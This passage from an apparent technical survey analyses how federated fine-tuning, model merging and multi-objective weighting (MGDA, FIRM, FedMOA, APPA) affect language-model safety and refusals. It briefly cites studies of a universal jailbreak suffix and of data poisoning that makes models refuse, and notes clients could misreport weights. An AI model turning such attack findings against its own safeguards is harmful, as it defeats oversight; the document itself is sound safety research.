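
If the particular parts have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average over K clients is about 1/√K as long as each one, or 35 percent for eight clients. The shared part keeps its full length and accumulates from round to round. Averaging therefore helps mainly when harmless datasets damage safety in different ways.

Some evidence suggests that the safety loss has a shared direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found drift along both of the danger directions they had built from different collections of harmful answers. Guo and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on randomly chosen examples led to a harmful-answer rate of 76.2 percent. Choosing examples that conflicted least with safety lowered the rate to 52.7 percent, which left most of the damage. However, Bakman and colleagues found that the changes behind the misplaced advice about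 gender, privacy and physical safety pointed in almost unrelated directions, so averaging clients from different fields might dilute those changes.

Experiments that merge separately tuned models give more direct evidence. In tests without any attack, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from five Llama2 models, each tuned for a different task. The average harmful-answer rate on AdvBench was 0.0 percent for both model sizes. Merging evidently does not have to reduce safety. But the separate models had inherited working refusals from the model they were all tuned from, so the test could not show whether merging repairs damaged refusals.

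Merging models can restore refusals if one of the models still has them. Alssum and colleagues merged each task model with the safe model by keeping, for every parameter, the value from whichever model had changed it more. This lowered the harmful-answer rate from 66.0 to 16.0 percent for the mathematics model and from 46.4 to 9.3 percent for the code model, though the coding score fell from 20.7 to 14.6 percent. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, made specialist models safer by mixing in the parameter changes from safety training. Kim and colleagues preserved safety by averaging a single model's parameters over the course of its training, which keeps the result closer to the model's earlier, safer versions.

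An unsafe model can make the merged model less safe. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. The size of this effect should depend on the unsafe model's share of the merge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed aligned Gemma and Qwen models with their unaligned originals in varying proportions. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the original's share rose and then settled near the original's level. An unsafe model typically has half the weight in a merge of two models, but only an eighth among eight equal clients.

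Averaging safe models doesn't guarantee a safe model either. If the safety basin is convex, the average of models inside it is also inside, but nothing guarantees that it is convex. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of the original models did.

Federated runs without attackers also show large safety losses. In the no-attack baselines of Ye, Chai and colleagues, the judged safety rate of Llama2-7B was 66 percent with one benign chat dataset and 43 percent with another, a 23-point difference from the choice of benign data alone. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a safety score of 38.5 for a federation whose clients each held 500 Alpaca examples and no safety data. These figures combine the effects of local training and averaging, so a project must also measure the clients' own models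 to separate the two.

### How far results from single-party tuning carry over

The local stage of a federated round is ordinary fine-tuning, so it carries the same risk of weakening safety, and the same simple remedies apply. Estimates of how much safety is lost don't transfer as well, partly because averaging interrupts each client's training after a few steps, while the t⁴ law, for instance, assumes one uninterrupted path. Averaging may slow the drift if clients' updates point in different directions, but if they point the same way, eighty rounds of ten steps could have much the same effect as one run of 800 steps.

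Most of the single-party experiments above used instruction tuning, so their results apply best to clients that also use it. Preference training can instead increase safety when the clients' comparisons favour harmless answers, as it did in the AdvBench experiment of Ye, Wang and colleagues. The effect also depends on the starting model, because a model with almost no safety training has little safety to lose. A flat refusal rate in such a model therefore doesn't show how a well-aligned model would change.

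### Separating local loss from the effect of averaging

A project can measure the two effects with a small trial. It tests the shared model first, and call its harmful-answer rate S₀. Each client then trains alone from that model, with the number of steps and learning rate planned for the real run, and the server tests every returned copy. This gives a rate Sₖ for each client and doesn't require the server to see anyone's data. Finally, the server averages the copies with the agreed shares pₖ and tests the result, S_avg. The total change splits into two parts:

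local effect = Σₖ pₖSₖ − S₀

averaging effect = S_avg − Σₖ pₖSₖ

In an invented example, the three organisations' shared model starts with a score of 5 percent. After local training, the tutoring company's copy scores 3 percent, the pharmacists' supplier's 40 percent and the telephone company's 20 percent. Weighted by their shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, these scores average 30.3 percent. If the averaged model scores 18 percent, local training added 25.3 points and averaging the copies removed 12.3.

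One trial is not enough, because chance alone can change the result substantially. When Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five different random seeds, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent in the most extreme case. An averaging effect of two or three points could not be distinguished from that much variation. Five seeds for each of three clients require 15 training runs, which is feasible with adapters, and averaging the resulting models requires no further training. The server should use the same test prompts and judge throughout, since different safety measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

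Averaging can also appear to protect safety because the model has learned less. When the changes specific to each client cancel, the averaged model ends up closer to where it started and keeps more of its old refusals. The server can check for this by shrinking one client's update to the length of the averaged update and testing the resulting model. If that model is as safe as the averaged one, averaging has protected safety mainly by undoing some of the training. Each safety figure should therefore be reported with a score on the client's own task.

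A one-round trial will miss a collapse that happens in a later round. The project should repeat the measurements at later rounds, starting each time from the current shared model, and compare the final model with models that clients trained alone for the same total number of steps. If the clients send ratings instead of parameters, there are no local copies to test, but the server can train a separate model on each client's ratings and test those models instead.

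The result suggests where to intervene. If most clients' copies lose safety, the easiest remedy to try is adding a few dozen to a few hundred safety examples to every client's local training. If only one copy does, that client's data and training settings should be checked before anyone suspects an attack. If the copies are safe but their average is not, no single client's data explains the loss, and the server should try different client shares in the average or more frequent averaging.

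## Letting each client balance its own objectives

So far, each client's objective weights have been fixed numbers, such as the tutoring company's 0.6 for harmlessness. The effect of fixed weights depends on how each reward or loss is scaled. Askin, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, trained a network to read two handwritten digits in one image, using a different type of loss for each. When they averaged the two losses, the network read one digit correctly 93.4 percent of the time and the other 10.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Their method, FedCMOO, recomputed the weights during training, which raised accuracy on the weaker digit to 95.0 percent but lowered it on the other to 70.3 percent.

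In a federation, the server can recompute the objective weights once for all clients, or each client can recompute its own. Recomputing them locally needs less communication and allows clients to differ, but noise can also make their weights diverge.

### How MGDA sets the weights

FedCMOO and FIRM, the method of Nourzad and colleagues, both build on MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. Let gⱼ be the gradient for objective j, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model improves that objective fastest. Its length shows how fast. MGDA looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

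minimise ‖w₁g₁ + … + w_M g_M‖²

The weights can't be negative, must add up to 1, and are chosen to make the combined gradient as short as possible. The model then moves along this gradient. A small enough step improves every objective that has a positive weight at the same rate, and every other objective at least as fast. If the shortest combined gradient is zero, no small change improves all the objectives at once, and the model is Pareto-stationary.

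For two objectives, *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning* (2024) gives the solution as a formula:

w₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

A result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. The dot product g₁·g₂ is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, negative when they conflict and zero when they are at right angles.

Suppose a client's two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 0.5. The first weight is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the second is 0.8. Per unit of step size, the model moves 0.2 along the first direction and 0.4 along the second, so both objectives improve by 0.2 (0.2 × 1 and 0.4 × 0.5).

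The shorter gradient got the larger weight, as it generally does in MGDA. If the model already refuses reliably, its safety gradient is likely to be short, so safety gets a large weight and is less likely to be sacrificed for helpfulness. But if the model is still unsafe, the safety gradient may be long, and safety gets a small weight when it has the most room to improve. *GDOD* (2023) describes the same problem for any undertrained objective, where MGDA may miss a large improvement because the other objective is already near its optimum and can't improve as much.

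Scaling up the safety reward does not help either. If the two gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, each objective gets a weight of 0.5 and improves by 0.5. Doubling the safety reward doubles its gradient and lowers the safety weight to 0.2. Measured on the original scale, safety then improves by only 0.4 and helpfulness by 0.8. If the client used fixed weights, doubling the safety reward would increase the improvement in safety.

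MGDA has no built-in priority for safety, and Pareto-stationarity is a weak guarantee. In the earlier one-parameter example, where x = 0 is the safest setting and x = 1 the most helpful, every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto-stationary because any move that improves one objective worsens the other. A model at x = 0.9 would count as a solution even though it is far above the clients' safety limit of 0.3.

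### Computing the weights at the server

In each round of FedCMOO, the server sends out the model, and each client computes one gradient per objective on a batch of its data. The client compresses and uploads these gradients. The server averages them across clients, uses MGDA to calculate one set of objective weights, and sends it back. All clients then train for several steps on the same weighted loss and return their updates for averaging.

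Every client uses the same objective weights, so differences in weights can't cause client drift, although classical client drift remains. The shared weights depend on the average gradients, so a client with an unusual need for safety affects them only through its share of the average. In a variant called FedCMOO-Pref, the operator can specify a ratio between the final losses, but that ratio applies to the whole federation. In Askin and colleagues' tests on images and molecules, with networks of at most 11.2 million parameters, the trained models followed moderate preferences well and very unequal ones less well.

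The drawback of this approach is the amount of data clients must upload. In an earlier method, FSMGDA, each client trains separately for every objective and uploads a full update for each. With d trained parameters and M objectives, each client uploads M × d numbers per round. In FedCMOO, each client compresses all its gradients to the size of one model and also sends one update, so it uploads about 2d numbers regardless of how many objectives there are. In FIRM, each client uploads only the d trained parameters.

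The following table applies this to the adapter of 4.2 million parameters that Ye, Wang and colleagues used, at four bytes per parameter.

| Method | Where the weights are computed | Upload per client and round | Two objectives | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMGDA | Server | M × d | 34 MB | 84 MB |
| FedCMOO | Server | about 2d | 34 MB | 34 MB |
| FedCMOO without compression | Server | (M + 1) × d | 50 MB | 101 MB |
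| FIRM | Client | d | 17 MB | 17 MB |

With only two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, FedCMOO's compression does not reduce communication compared with FSMGDA. Nourzad and colleagues call the server-based approach impractical for large language models. Their argument is strong when clients are phones or train all the parameters, but 50 megabytes per round is hardly an obstacle for a few companies exchanging adapters, so they can choose a method on other grounds. Compression also takes extra computation on the client and makes the server's estimate of the gradients less accurate, and FedCMOO needs an additional exchange in every round before local training can start.

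### Computing the weights at the client

In FIRM, each client samples a batch of prompts, generates answers, scores them with one reward model per objective and computes a PPO gradient for each. It solves the MGDA problem itself, takes a step and repeats. After its local steps, it returns its adapter for averaging.

The weakness of this design is disagreement drift. Suppose a second client has the same two gradient directions as the client above, but sampling noise gives it lengths of 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5. Its weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the reverse of the first client's. FIRM reduces such differences by adding a penalty to the MGDA problem:

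minimise ‖w₁g₁ + … + w_M g_M‖² + β(w₁² + … + w_M²)

The penalty is smallest when all weights are equal, and a larger β pulls them harder towards that point. For two objectives, the formula becomes

w₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂ + β) / (‖g₁ − g₂‖² + 2β)

With β = 1, the first client's weights change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.385 and 0.615, and the second client's from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.615 and 0.385. These values use a penalty written with β. Nourzad and colleagues write it that way in one equation but use β/2 in others, so anyone reproducing the result should check which form applies. With β/2, the first client's weights would be 0.333 and 0.667.

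In this example, the clients' disagreement slows training. A server that averaged the gradients before applying MGDA would move the model 0.375 in each direction. When the clients choose their own weights, their average update moves the model 0.3 in each direction without a penalty and 0.346 with a penalty of β = 1. The balance between the objectives stays the same because the clients' errors mirror each other. With real data the errors may not be symmetric, and the balance could then shift too.

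The penalty also weakens MGDA's guarantee that every objective improves. For example, a safety gradient of length 0.2 and a helpfulness gradient of length 1 might partly conflict, with a dot product of −0.1. MGDA gives the shorter safety gradient a weight of 0.89, and both objectives improve. With β = 1, the penalty pulls the weights towards equality, so the safety weight drops to 0.65 and the step makes the model slightly less safe.

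FIRM's actual penalty is much smaller than the penalties in these examples. Before solving for the weights, the software divides all products between gradients by the average squared gradient length, so that β has a similar effect throughout training. It then uses β = 0.01, with the β/2 convention. At that setting, the first client's weights would move only from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.201 and 0.799.

A client can also build a preference into the penalty. FIRM's extended version replaces the common β with a separate term 1/pⱼ for each objective, so a higher preference pⱼ lowers the penalty on a large weight. The same preferences can still produce different weights on different clients. If both clients above set p to 1 for the first objective and 0.25 for the second, the first objective gets a weight of 0.63 on one client and 0.80 on the other. Preferences of 4 and 1 have the same ratio, but they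 change those weights to 0.43 and 0.80. Agreeing on a four-to-one ratio therefore doesn't settle how much weight each client gives to safety.

### What the convergence bound covers

Nourzad and colleagues prove that a simplified version of FIRM approaches a Pareto-stationary point. Their bound limits the average squared length of the combined gradient, which is zero at such a point. Up to constant factors, it is

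log T/(αT) + 1/(CB) + bias + α²K² + √(M³)·αK/(β√B)

T is the length of training, α the learning rate, C the number of clients, B the batch size, K the number of local steps between averages, M the number of objectives and β the strength of the penalty. The first term shrinks with training, and the second is sampling noise, which more clients and larger batches reduce. The bias term covers errors in PPO's critic and differences between the clients. The α²K² term is the usual client drift.

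The last term, disagreement drift, doubles if clients take twice as many local steps and halves if the batch is four times as large or β is twice as large. Going from two objectives to three raises it by 84 percent. Because the constants are unknown, the bound doesn't predict how large the drift will be in a given project. It is mainly a guide to which settings may reduce it.

Even that suggestion about batch size needs a correction. The derivation in the appendix of the same paper does not produce a product of αK and 1/√B. It produces a sum, roughly

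(√(M³)/β) · (1/√B + αK + ζ + critic errors)

where ζ measures how much the clients' true gradients differ because of their rewards and surroundings. Larger batches reduce only the first part of the sum. If clients have different ideas of harmlessness, ζ stays, and so does the drift it causes. Raising β still shrinks the whole expression, but it works on every difference between clients, whatever the reason. A very large β gives every objective the same weight on every client, which removes the noise along with any honest difference in how much safety each client's situation requires.

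The proof also replaces PPO with a simpler algorithm that uses a linear critic, and it smooths the weights over time, which the algorithm for language models does not do.

### When diverging weights are harmless

Clients' weights can diverge completely without affecting the model. For example, two clients might have gradients that all point in the same direction, with lengths 1.01 and 1 for the two objectives on the first client and 1 and 1.01 on the second. MGDA puts all the weight on the shorter gradient, so the first client's weights are 0 and 1 and the second's are 1 and 0, yet both clients make the same update, of length 1. If the directions differed by a small angle, the updates would differ slightly, but the weights could still be at opposite extremes.

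A chart of objective weights is therefore weak evidence of damage. A better measure is the quantity that the proof bounds, which is each client's deviation from the average weights multiplied by that client's gradients and averaged over clients. Its length is 25 percent of the combined update's in the example with gradients at right angles, but only 0.5 percent in the example with parallel gradients, even though the weights there are further apart. The next step of the proof removes this distinction by replacing the gradients with an upper bound on their length, which leaves only the differences in weights.

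*CRAFT* (2026) tests for harm to a client more directly, by taking the dot product of the client's own update and the combined update. If it is negative, the combined update probably increases that client's loss. But a client's update already mixes its objectives, so the dot product can be positive even when the combined update reduces safety. To test for safety, the client should instead compare the combined update with its safety gradient alone, which it can do locally and report as a single number.

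Disagreement between pairs of clients is a weaker sign that adjusting the average will help than disagreement between clients and the average. In image-recognition experiments, *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) compares plain averaging with a rule that adjusts the average to avoid working against any client. In one setting, 99 percent of client pairs conflicted in a typical round, but the plain average worked against some client in only 6 percent of the measurements, and the rule brought no benefit. The rule helped in two settings where the plain average worked against some client in 83 and 98 percent of the measurements. A gain on another dataset, of pet photographs, did not fit this pattern, and none of the experiments involved language models.

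### What the FIRM experiments tested

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, with 8 clients over 16 rounds. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and each client received a different mix. Two reward models scored the answers from 0 to 1. FIRM reached higher helpfulness and similar harmlessness compared with FedCMOO without compression, and its weights changed more smoothly. Nourzad and colleagues suggest that the server's weights went out of date between rounds and then overcorrected, whereas FIRM's clients adjusted theirs at every step. A server that averaged more often might close some of this gap, but they did not report testing this.

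One experiment tested the penalty's effect by training two clients with β = 0.05 and again with β = 0, which removes it. Without the penalty, the clients' weights drifted apart, harmlessness stayed low and helpfulness levelled off at about 0.46. With it, both rewards were better and the weights were more consistent. This is the best evidence that disagreement drift can do damage in practice, but the test used only two clients and a β five times as large as in the main experiment.

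The difference in β could matter. With the almost parallel gradients of lengths 1.01 and 1, β = 0.05 would change the weights from 0 and 1 to 0.30 and 0.70, but β = 0.01 would leave them unchanged. So the ablation doesn't show that the penalty explains FIRM's results in the main comparison.

The lack of a fixed-weight baseline is a more important gap. If every client gave both objectives a weight of 0.5, there would be no disagreement drift, and the clients would not have to solve for their weights. FIRM with a very large β amounts to the same thing. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether the benefit comes from adapting the weights or from keeping them close together.

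Other runs tested more objectives and a larger model. The scores before and after training were:

| Run | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM, three objectives | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 0.85 → 0.99 |
| FedCMOO, three objectives (final score only) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| FIRM, Llama-3.1-8B, two clients | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.70 | not used |

Nourzad and colleagues attribute FedCMOO's poor result with three objectives to a collapse into very short answers. That can't be the full explanation, because FIRM scored even higher for conciseness while also becoming more helpful. In the run with the 8-billion-parameter model, helpfulness rose by 0.22 points and harmlessness by 0.03, so equal progress at each small step did not produce equal progress over the run. Increasing the number of clients from 8 to 16 hardly changed the weights.

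These harmlessness figures are reward-model scores, and the paper reports no refusal test. It prints a few answers to one risky question, whether it is all right to shoot somebody who breaks in. With balanced preferences, the answer was to ask a lawyer or the police. With training mainly for harmlessness, the answer was no, with a suggestion to call the police. With training mainly for helpfulness, the answer was that the user could certainly shoot the intruder, followed by advice to be cautious. One prompt is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a change in preferences can break a behaviour that every client would want to keep. Because the clients share one model, the change would affect all of them.

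The experiment that comes closest to honest disagreement between clients gave half of them a different reward model for helpfulness. The objective weights and final rewards hardly changed, which the paper presents as evidence that FIRM can handle diverse clients. But all clients used the same reward model for harmlessness, so the experiment did not test disagreement about what makes an answer safe. The preference experiments did not test disagreement over safety either, because each run produced a model for one preference vector and did not mix cautious clients with permissive ones.

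### FedMOA's adaptive weights

FedMOA, by Wang and colleagues, adjusts the weights by a different signal. For each objective, the client compares the current gradient with the previous one and updates the weight:

new weight = old weight + s · (current gradient · previous gradient)

Here, s is a small step size. If the two gradients point the same way, training is still making steady progress on that objective, and its weight rises. If they point in opposite directions, the objective is probably fluctuating around its best value, and its weight falls. The client then rescales the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1. To save computation, it uses gradients at one internal layer of the model instead of gradients for all the parameters.

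FedMOA was designed for mathematics and programming, where models quickly learn to format an answer properly but take longer to get it right. It makes sense there to lower the weight of formatting once the model has mastered it. The same rule could be risky for safety. When a model refuses reliably, its safety gradient is close to zero, so the safety weight stops rising and falls relative to the helpfulness weight. MGDA, by contrast, tends to give more weight to an objective the model has nearly mastered. A client that uses FedMOA would depend on the safety gradient growing again once refusals weaken, which can only happen if its training batches still contain harmful requests.

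The server also uses the reported weights. It groups clients by task and, within each group, gives more influence to those with a low weight on accuracy, assuming they have already made good progress. Influence is proportional to the exponential of 1/w, where w is the accuracy weight, so it is very sensitive to w. Between two clients with accuracy weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the first gets 62 percent of the influence. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, the first gets 95 percent. Applied to safety, this rule would not distinguish a client that has finished learning to refuse from one that never cared about refusals, and would give either of them most of the influence. A client could also misreport its weight.

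Wang and colleagues tested FedMOA on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against a version that used ordinary GRPO and FedAvg. Every client had a reward for correct answers, but clients differed in their secondary rewards, such as those for format, length or the number of tags.

| Accuracy with differing rewards | FedAvg | FedMOA |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), same data source | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH), same data source | 65.8% | 67.0% |
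| Programming (HumanEval), same data source | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| School mathematics, different data sources | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Harder mathematics, different data sources | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| Programming, different data sources | 50.6% | 52.4% |

The gains are consistent but small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each improvement in programming means three more problems solved. In the MATH test with different data sources, the new server rule alone raised accuracy from 62.6 to 64.0 percent and left the average reward almost unchanged. Adding the adaptive weights brought accuracy to 64.8 percent and raised the average reward from 0.776 to 0.827. The experiments support adapting weights when clients share a main goal and differ about secondary ones, but none of the rewards measured safety.

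### Experiments with different safety preferences

Two later experiments come closer to the missing test. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* divides ten simulated clients into some that hold only comparisons about helpfulness and some that hold only comparisons about harmlessness. This is like giving safety a weight of 0 on some clients and 1 on the others, although the difference lies in their data. One of the methods it tests is FedBiscuit, the preference-selector method of Wu and colleagues. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline:

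| Clients with harmlessness data | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.2% | 70.2% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 75.1% |
| 70% | 45.3% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 44.2% | 78.2% |

As the share of harmlessness clients rises, the model becomes safer and less helpful, as expected from the one-parameter example. The effect is moderate: quadrupling that share raised the harmlessness score by 8 points. The paper gives margins of error only for the even split, 1.4 points for helpfulness and 2.3 for harmlessness, so the smallest differences between rows may be noise. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters. The server did the final training centrally, so the result provides little evidence about averaging clients' models or about disagreement drift.

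Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, gave each client its own explicit preference between helpfulness and safety. They explain how opposed preferences interfere. Suppose a cautious client's update would move the model 1 unit towards its preferred balance, and the updates of seven permissive clients would each move it 0.5 units away. Averaging the eight updates leaves the model (7 × 0.5 − 1)/8 = 0.31 units further from the cautious client's preferred balance than it was before the round. This would happen even if the gradients had no noise.

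Their method, APO, avoids some of this interference by grouping compatible clients and training a separate starting model for each group. Each client then adapts its group's model with 20 of its own examples. On a dataset of helpfulness and safety preferences, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.83 with APO and 0.76 with FedAvg on a score that weights helpfulness and safety by each client's preferences. The largest gains went to groups that cared more about helpfulness, for which the dataset had far more examples.

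A preference-weighted score can stay high even when a model becomes less safe, because a client that gives safety a weight of 0.1 can score well with a model that rarely refuses. Yang and colleagues also scored each client's model after the client had adapted it, so their main results don't show how safe a single shared model would be.

A consortium could run the missing experiment at modest cost. It would give all clients the same prompts and reward models, set the safety preference high on some and low on others, and compare FIRM with fixed weights that have the same average. It would repeat each run with several seeds and test the shared model on harmful requests, to separate the effect of the clients' disagreement from the noise that FIRM's penalty was designed to remove.

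## Combining clients' preferences at the server, or keeping them separate

The parameters that clients send to the server don't show how strongly each client liked or disliked a particular answer. If clients send scores instead, the scores show exactly where they disagree, and the server needs a rule for settling those disagreements. Clients can also avoid part of the problem by learning together what they have in common and keeping their own preferences separate.

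### How clients score the server's answers

In the scoring design, the clients rate the server's answers and only the server trains the language model. Before each PPO update, the server has to combine the clients' scores for each answer into a single reward. The clients need much less hardware than in FIRM, but they have to respond in every round.

The scores also have to be on the same scale. If one client rates answers from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, the first client dominates the average. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, each client therefore subtracts the mean score on its own training data and divides by the standard deviation. This makes the units comparable but hides how strongly a client feels. A client that finds nearly every answer acceptable and a client that considers half of them dangerous return scores with the same spread. A score of zero means only that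 an answer is typical of that client's data, so a client whose data contain many harmful answers may give a mildly harmful one a good score.

### Average, minimum, maximum and log-sum-exp

The average counts all clients equally, the minimum takes the lowest score for each answer, and the maximum takes the highest. The log-sum-exp rule covers the range between them:

combined score = (1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N]

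Here r₁ to r_N are the scores of the N clients. When α is close to zero, the result is close to the average. A negative α gives low scores more influence, and the result approaches the minimum as α becomes more negative. A positive α moves the result towards the maximum.

The three organisations' invented scores for the paracetamol question show how much the choice matters:

| | Full answer | Short refusal | Short harmful answer |
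|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring company | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Pharmacists' supplier | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Telephone company | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Log-sum-exp, α = −20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The refusal ranks first under the average and the maximum, but not under the minimum, which favors the full answer. This is because the pharmacists' supplier dislikes the refusal slightly more than the telephone company dislikes the full answer. With log-sum-exp, the top-ranked response changes from the refusal to the full answer when α falls to about −14.

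The harmful answer has a higher average score than the full one because it is short. It has the lowest minimum score, but only because the tutoring company objects to it. If the tutoring company left the consortium, the harmful answer would rank first under the minimum rule, with a score of 0.72 compared with 0.45 for the full answer and 0.43 for the refusal. The minimum rule protects whichever client is least satisfied, which may be the one that wants fewer refusals. It also discards every score except the lowest, so the model learns from only one client at a time.

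### APPA's history-based weights

APPA, the method of Srewa and colleagues, gives more weight to clients that have been dissatisfied for some time. The server keeps a running score h for each client, made up of 80 percent of its previous value and 20 percent of the client's average score in the latest round. It then calculates a weight for client k:

αₖ = e^((1 − hₖ)/0.1) / (sum of the same expression over all clients)

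The weights add up to 1, and a client whose running score is 0.2 lower than another's gets 7.4 times its weight. The combined score is

log[(e^(α₁r₁) + … + e^(α_N r_N)) / N]

Suppose the running scores are 0.5 for the pharmacists' supplier and 0.7 for the other two organisations. The supplier then gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each. The refusal now gets a combined score of 0.172, while the full answer and the harmful answer both get about 0.258. If the tutoring company has the low running score instead, the refusal gets 0.270, the full answer 0.195 and the harmful answer 0.150. These totals are lower than the clients' own scores, but only the differences between them affect PPO, because the software rescales rewards within each batch.

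Each client gave the answers the same scores in both cases. The ranking changed because a different client had been unhappy with earlier answers, and those answers may have had nothing to do with safety. This is a reasonable way to share influence over matters of taste or opinion, but a poor way to decide how to treat a harmful request. It also gives clients a reason to understate their scores.

Only the weights protect dissatisfied clients. The formula itself slightly favours whichever client gives the higher score, because all the αs are positive. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that a client with a larger α usually has more influence on the update, but not in every batch.

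APPA uses these weights only when the scores are unequal enough. For each question, the server calculates

1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

across the clients' scores, and the average over all questions is the Fairness Index. The refusal's scores of 0.75, 0.43 and 0.71 have a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives an index of 0.95. At 0.99 or above, where the standard deviation is no more than about a tenth of the mean, APPA goes back to the plain average. The index measures equality and not satisfaction, so it equals 1 if every client gives every answer a score of 0.1.

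### Results on opinion surveys

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared an earlier version of the adaptive rule with the three simple ones. They treated countries as clients and trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. The model's two tasks were to rank the options by expected popularity and to estimate the share of people who would choose each one.

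In the ranking task, one of the rewards was the Borda score, which gives credit for each option in the right position, with the most for the top places. With this reward, the adaptive rule averaged 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the plain average, 0.54 for the maximum and 0.53 for the minimum. The worst-served country did slightly better with the plain average (0.47) than with the adaptive rule (0.45). According to the paper's discussion, the adaptive rule gave the best result for the worst-served country, but the 0.61 cited there is the average across countries in the paper's results table.

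For estimating shares, the paper recommends the adaptive rule with either of two rewards. With both rewards, the adaptive rule's results are almost identical to those of plain averaging, probably because the two rules were the same in practice. This version of the adaptive rule switched to the plain average whenever the Fairness Index reached 0.9, and the index was already 0.97 or higher before PPO began.

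The 2026 study raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. It used the Pew questions (GlobalQA) and OpinionQA, a survey of American demographic groups. The table gives the ranking results for the worst-served group, with the average across groups in brackets.

| Survey and model | Before training | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma | 0.434 (0.461) | 0.420 (0.475) | 0.359 (0.469) | 0.461 (0.511) |
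| GlobalQA, Llama | 0.351 (0.363) | 0.431 (0.451) | 0.417 (0.526) | 0.487 (0.536) |
| GlobalQA, Qwen | 0.277 (0.326) | 0.409 (0.422) | 0.353 (0.416) | 0.429 (0.442) |
| OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.255 (0.383) | 0.312 (0.500) | 0.309 (0.518) | 0.315 (0.503) |
| OpinionQA, Llama | 0.231 (0.364) | 0.294 (0.434) | 0.270 (0.475) | 0.285 (0.499) |
| OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.218 (0.334) | 0.237 (0.428) | 0.210 (0.424) | 0.230 (0.450) |

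Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging. That figure matches the Gemma model's results on GlobalQA, where the worst-served country scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. Its score before any training was 0.434, so averaging had lowered it and APPA raised it by only 6 percent.

The minimum rule did best for the worst-served group in two of the OpinionQA rankings, with Llama and Qwen, though its average was lower than APPA's. It also did best when Qwen estimated shares on OpinionQA, with an average score of 0.823 compared with APPA's 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. In the other five share-estimation tests, APPA scored best both on average and for the worst-served group, but it usually led averaging by only two or three hundredths. The exception was Qwen on GlobalQA, where the worst-served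 country scored 0.706 with averaging and 0.809 with APPA. The results tables have no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be noise.

All these scores measure agreement with opinions on questions such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. Neither study tested harmful behaviour, so a rule that scores equally well for every country might still produce a model that explains how to poison someone.

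Many countries had answered only some of the survey questions, so Srewa and colleagues filled the gaps in the clients' targets using *PluralLLM* (2025), a small model that predicts a group's answers from a few examples. Clients train this model jointly using FedAvg, and the researchers then used its predictions for both the training rewards and the final test. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from matching the predictor's mistakes. Sharing one predictor could also make the groups look more alike than they are, which would make a fair compromise look easier than it is.

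### Preference selectors and majority votes

Wu and colleagues collect choices instead of scores. In their simpler method, FedBis, all clients train one shared selector, which reads two answers together and outputs only "A" or "B". This takes less memory than an ordinary reward model, which processes the answers separately and stores intermediate results for each. The clients train on every pair in both orders so that the selector can't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. The selector then labels pairs of the server's own answers for DPO.

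FedBiscuit, the version with several selectors, first trains each selector for 50 rounds on randomly chosen clients. After that, the server regularly sends all selectors to all clients, and each client joins the group of the selector that best predicts its choices. The server then moves clients out of crowded groups until the group sizes differ by at most one. Wu and colleagues chose this design because they expected that clients with similar preferences would train better together and that the weaknesses of several selectors would be harder for a language model to exploit than those of one.

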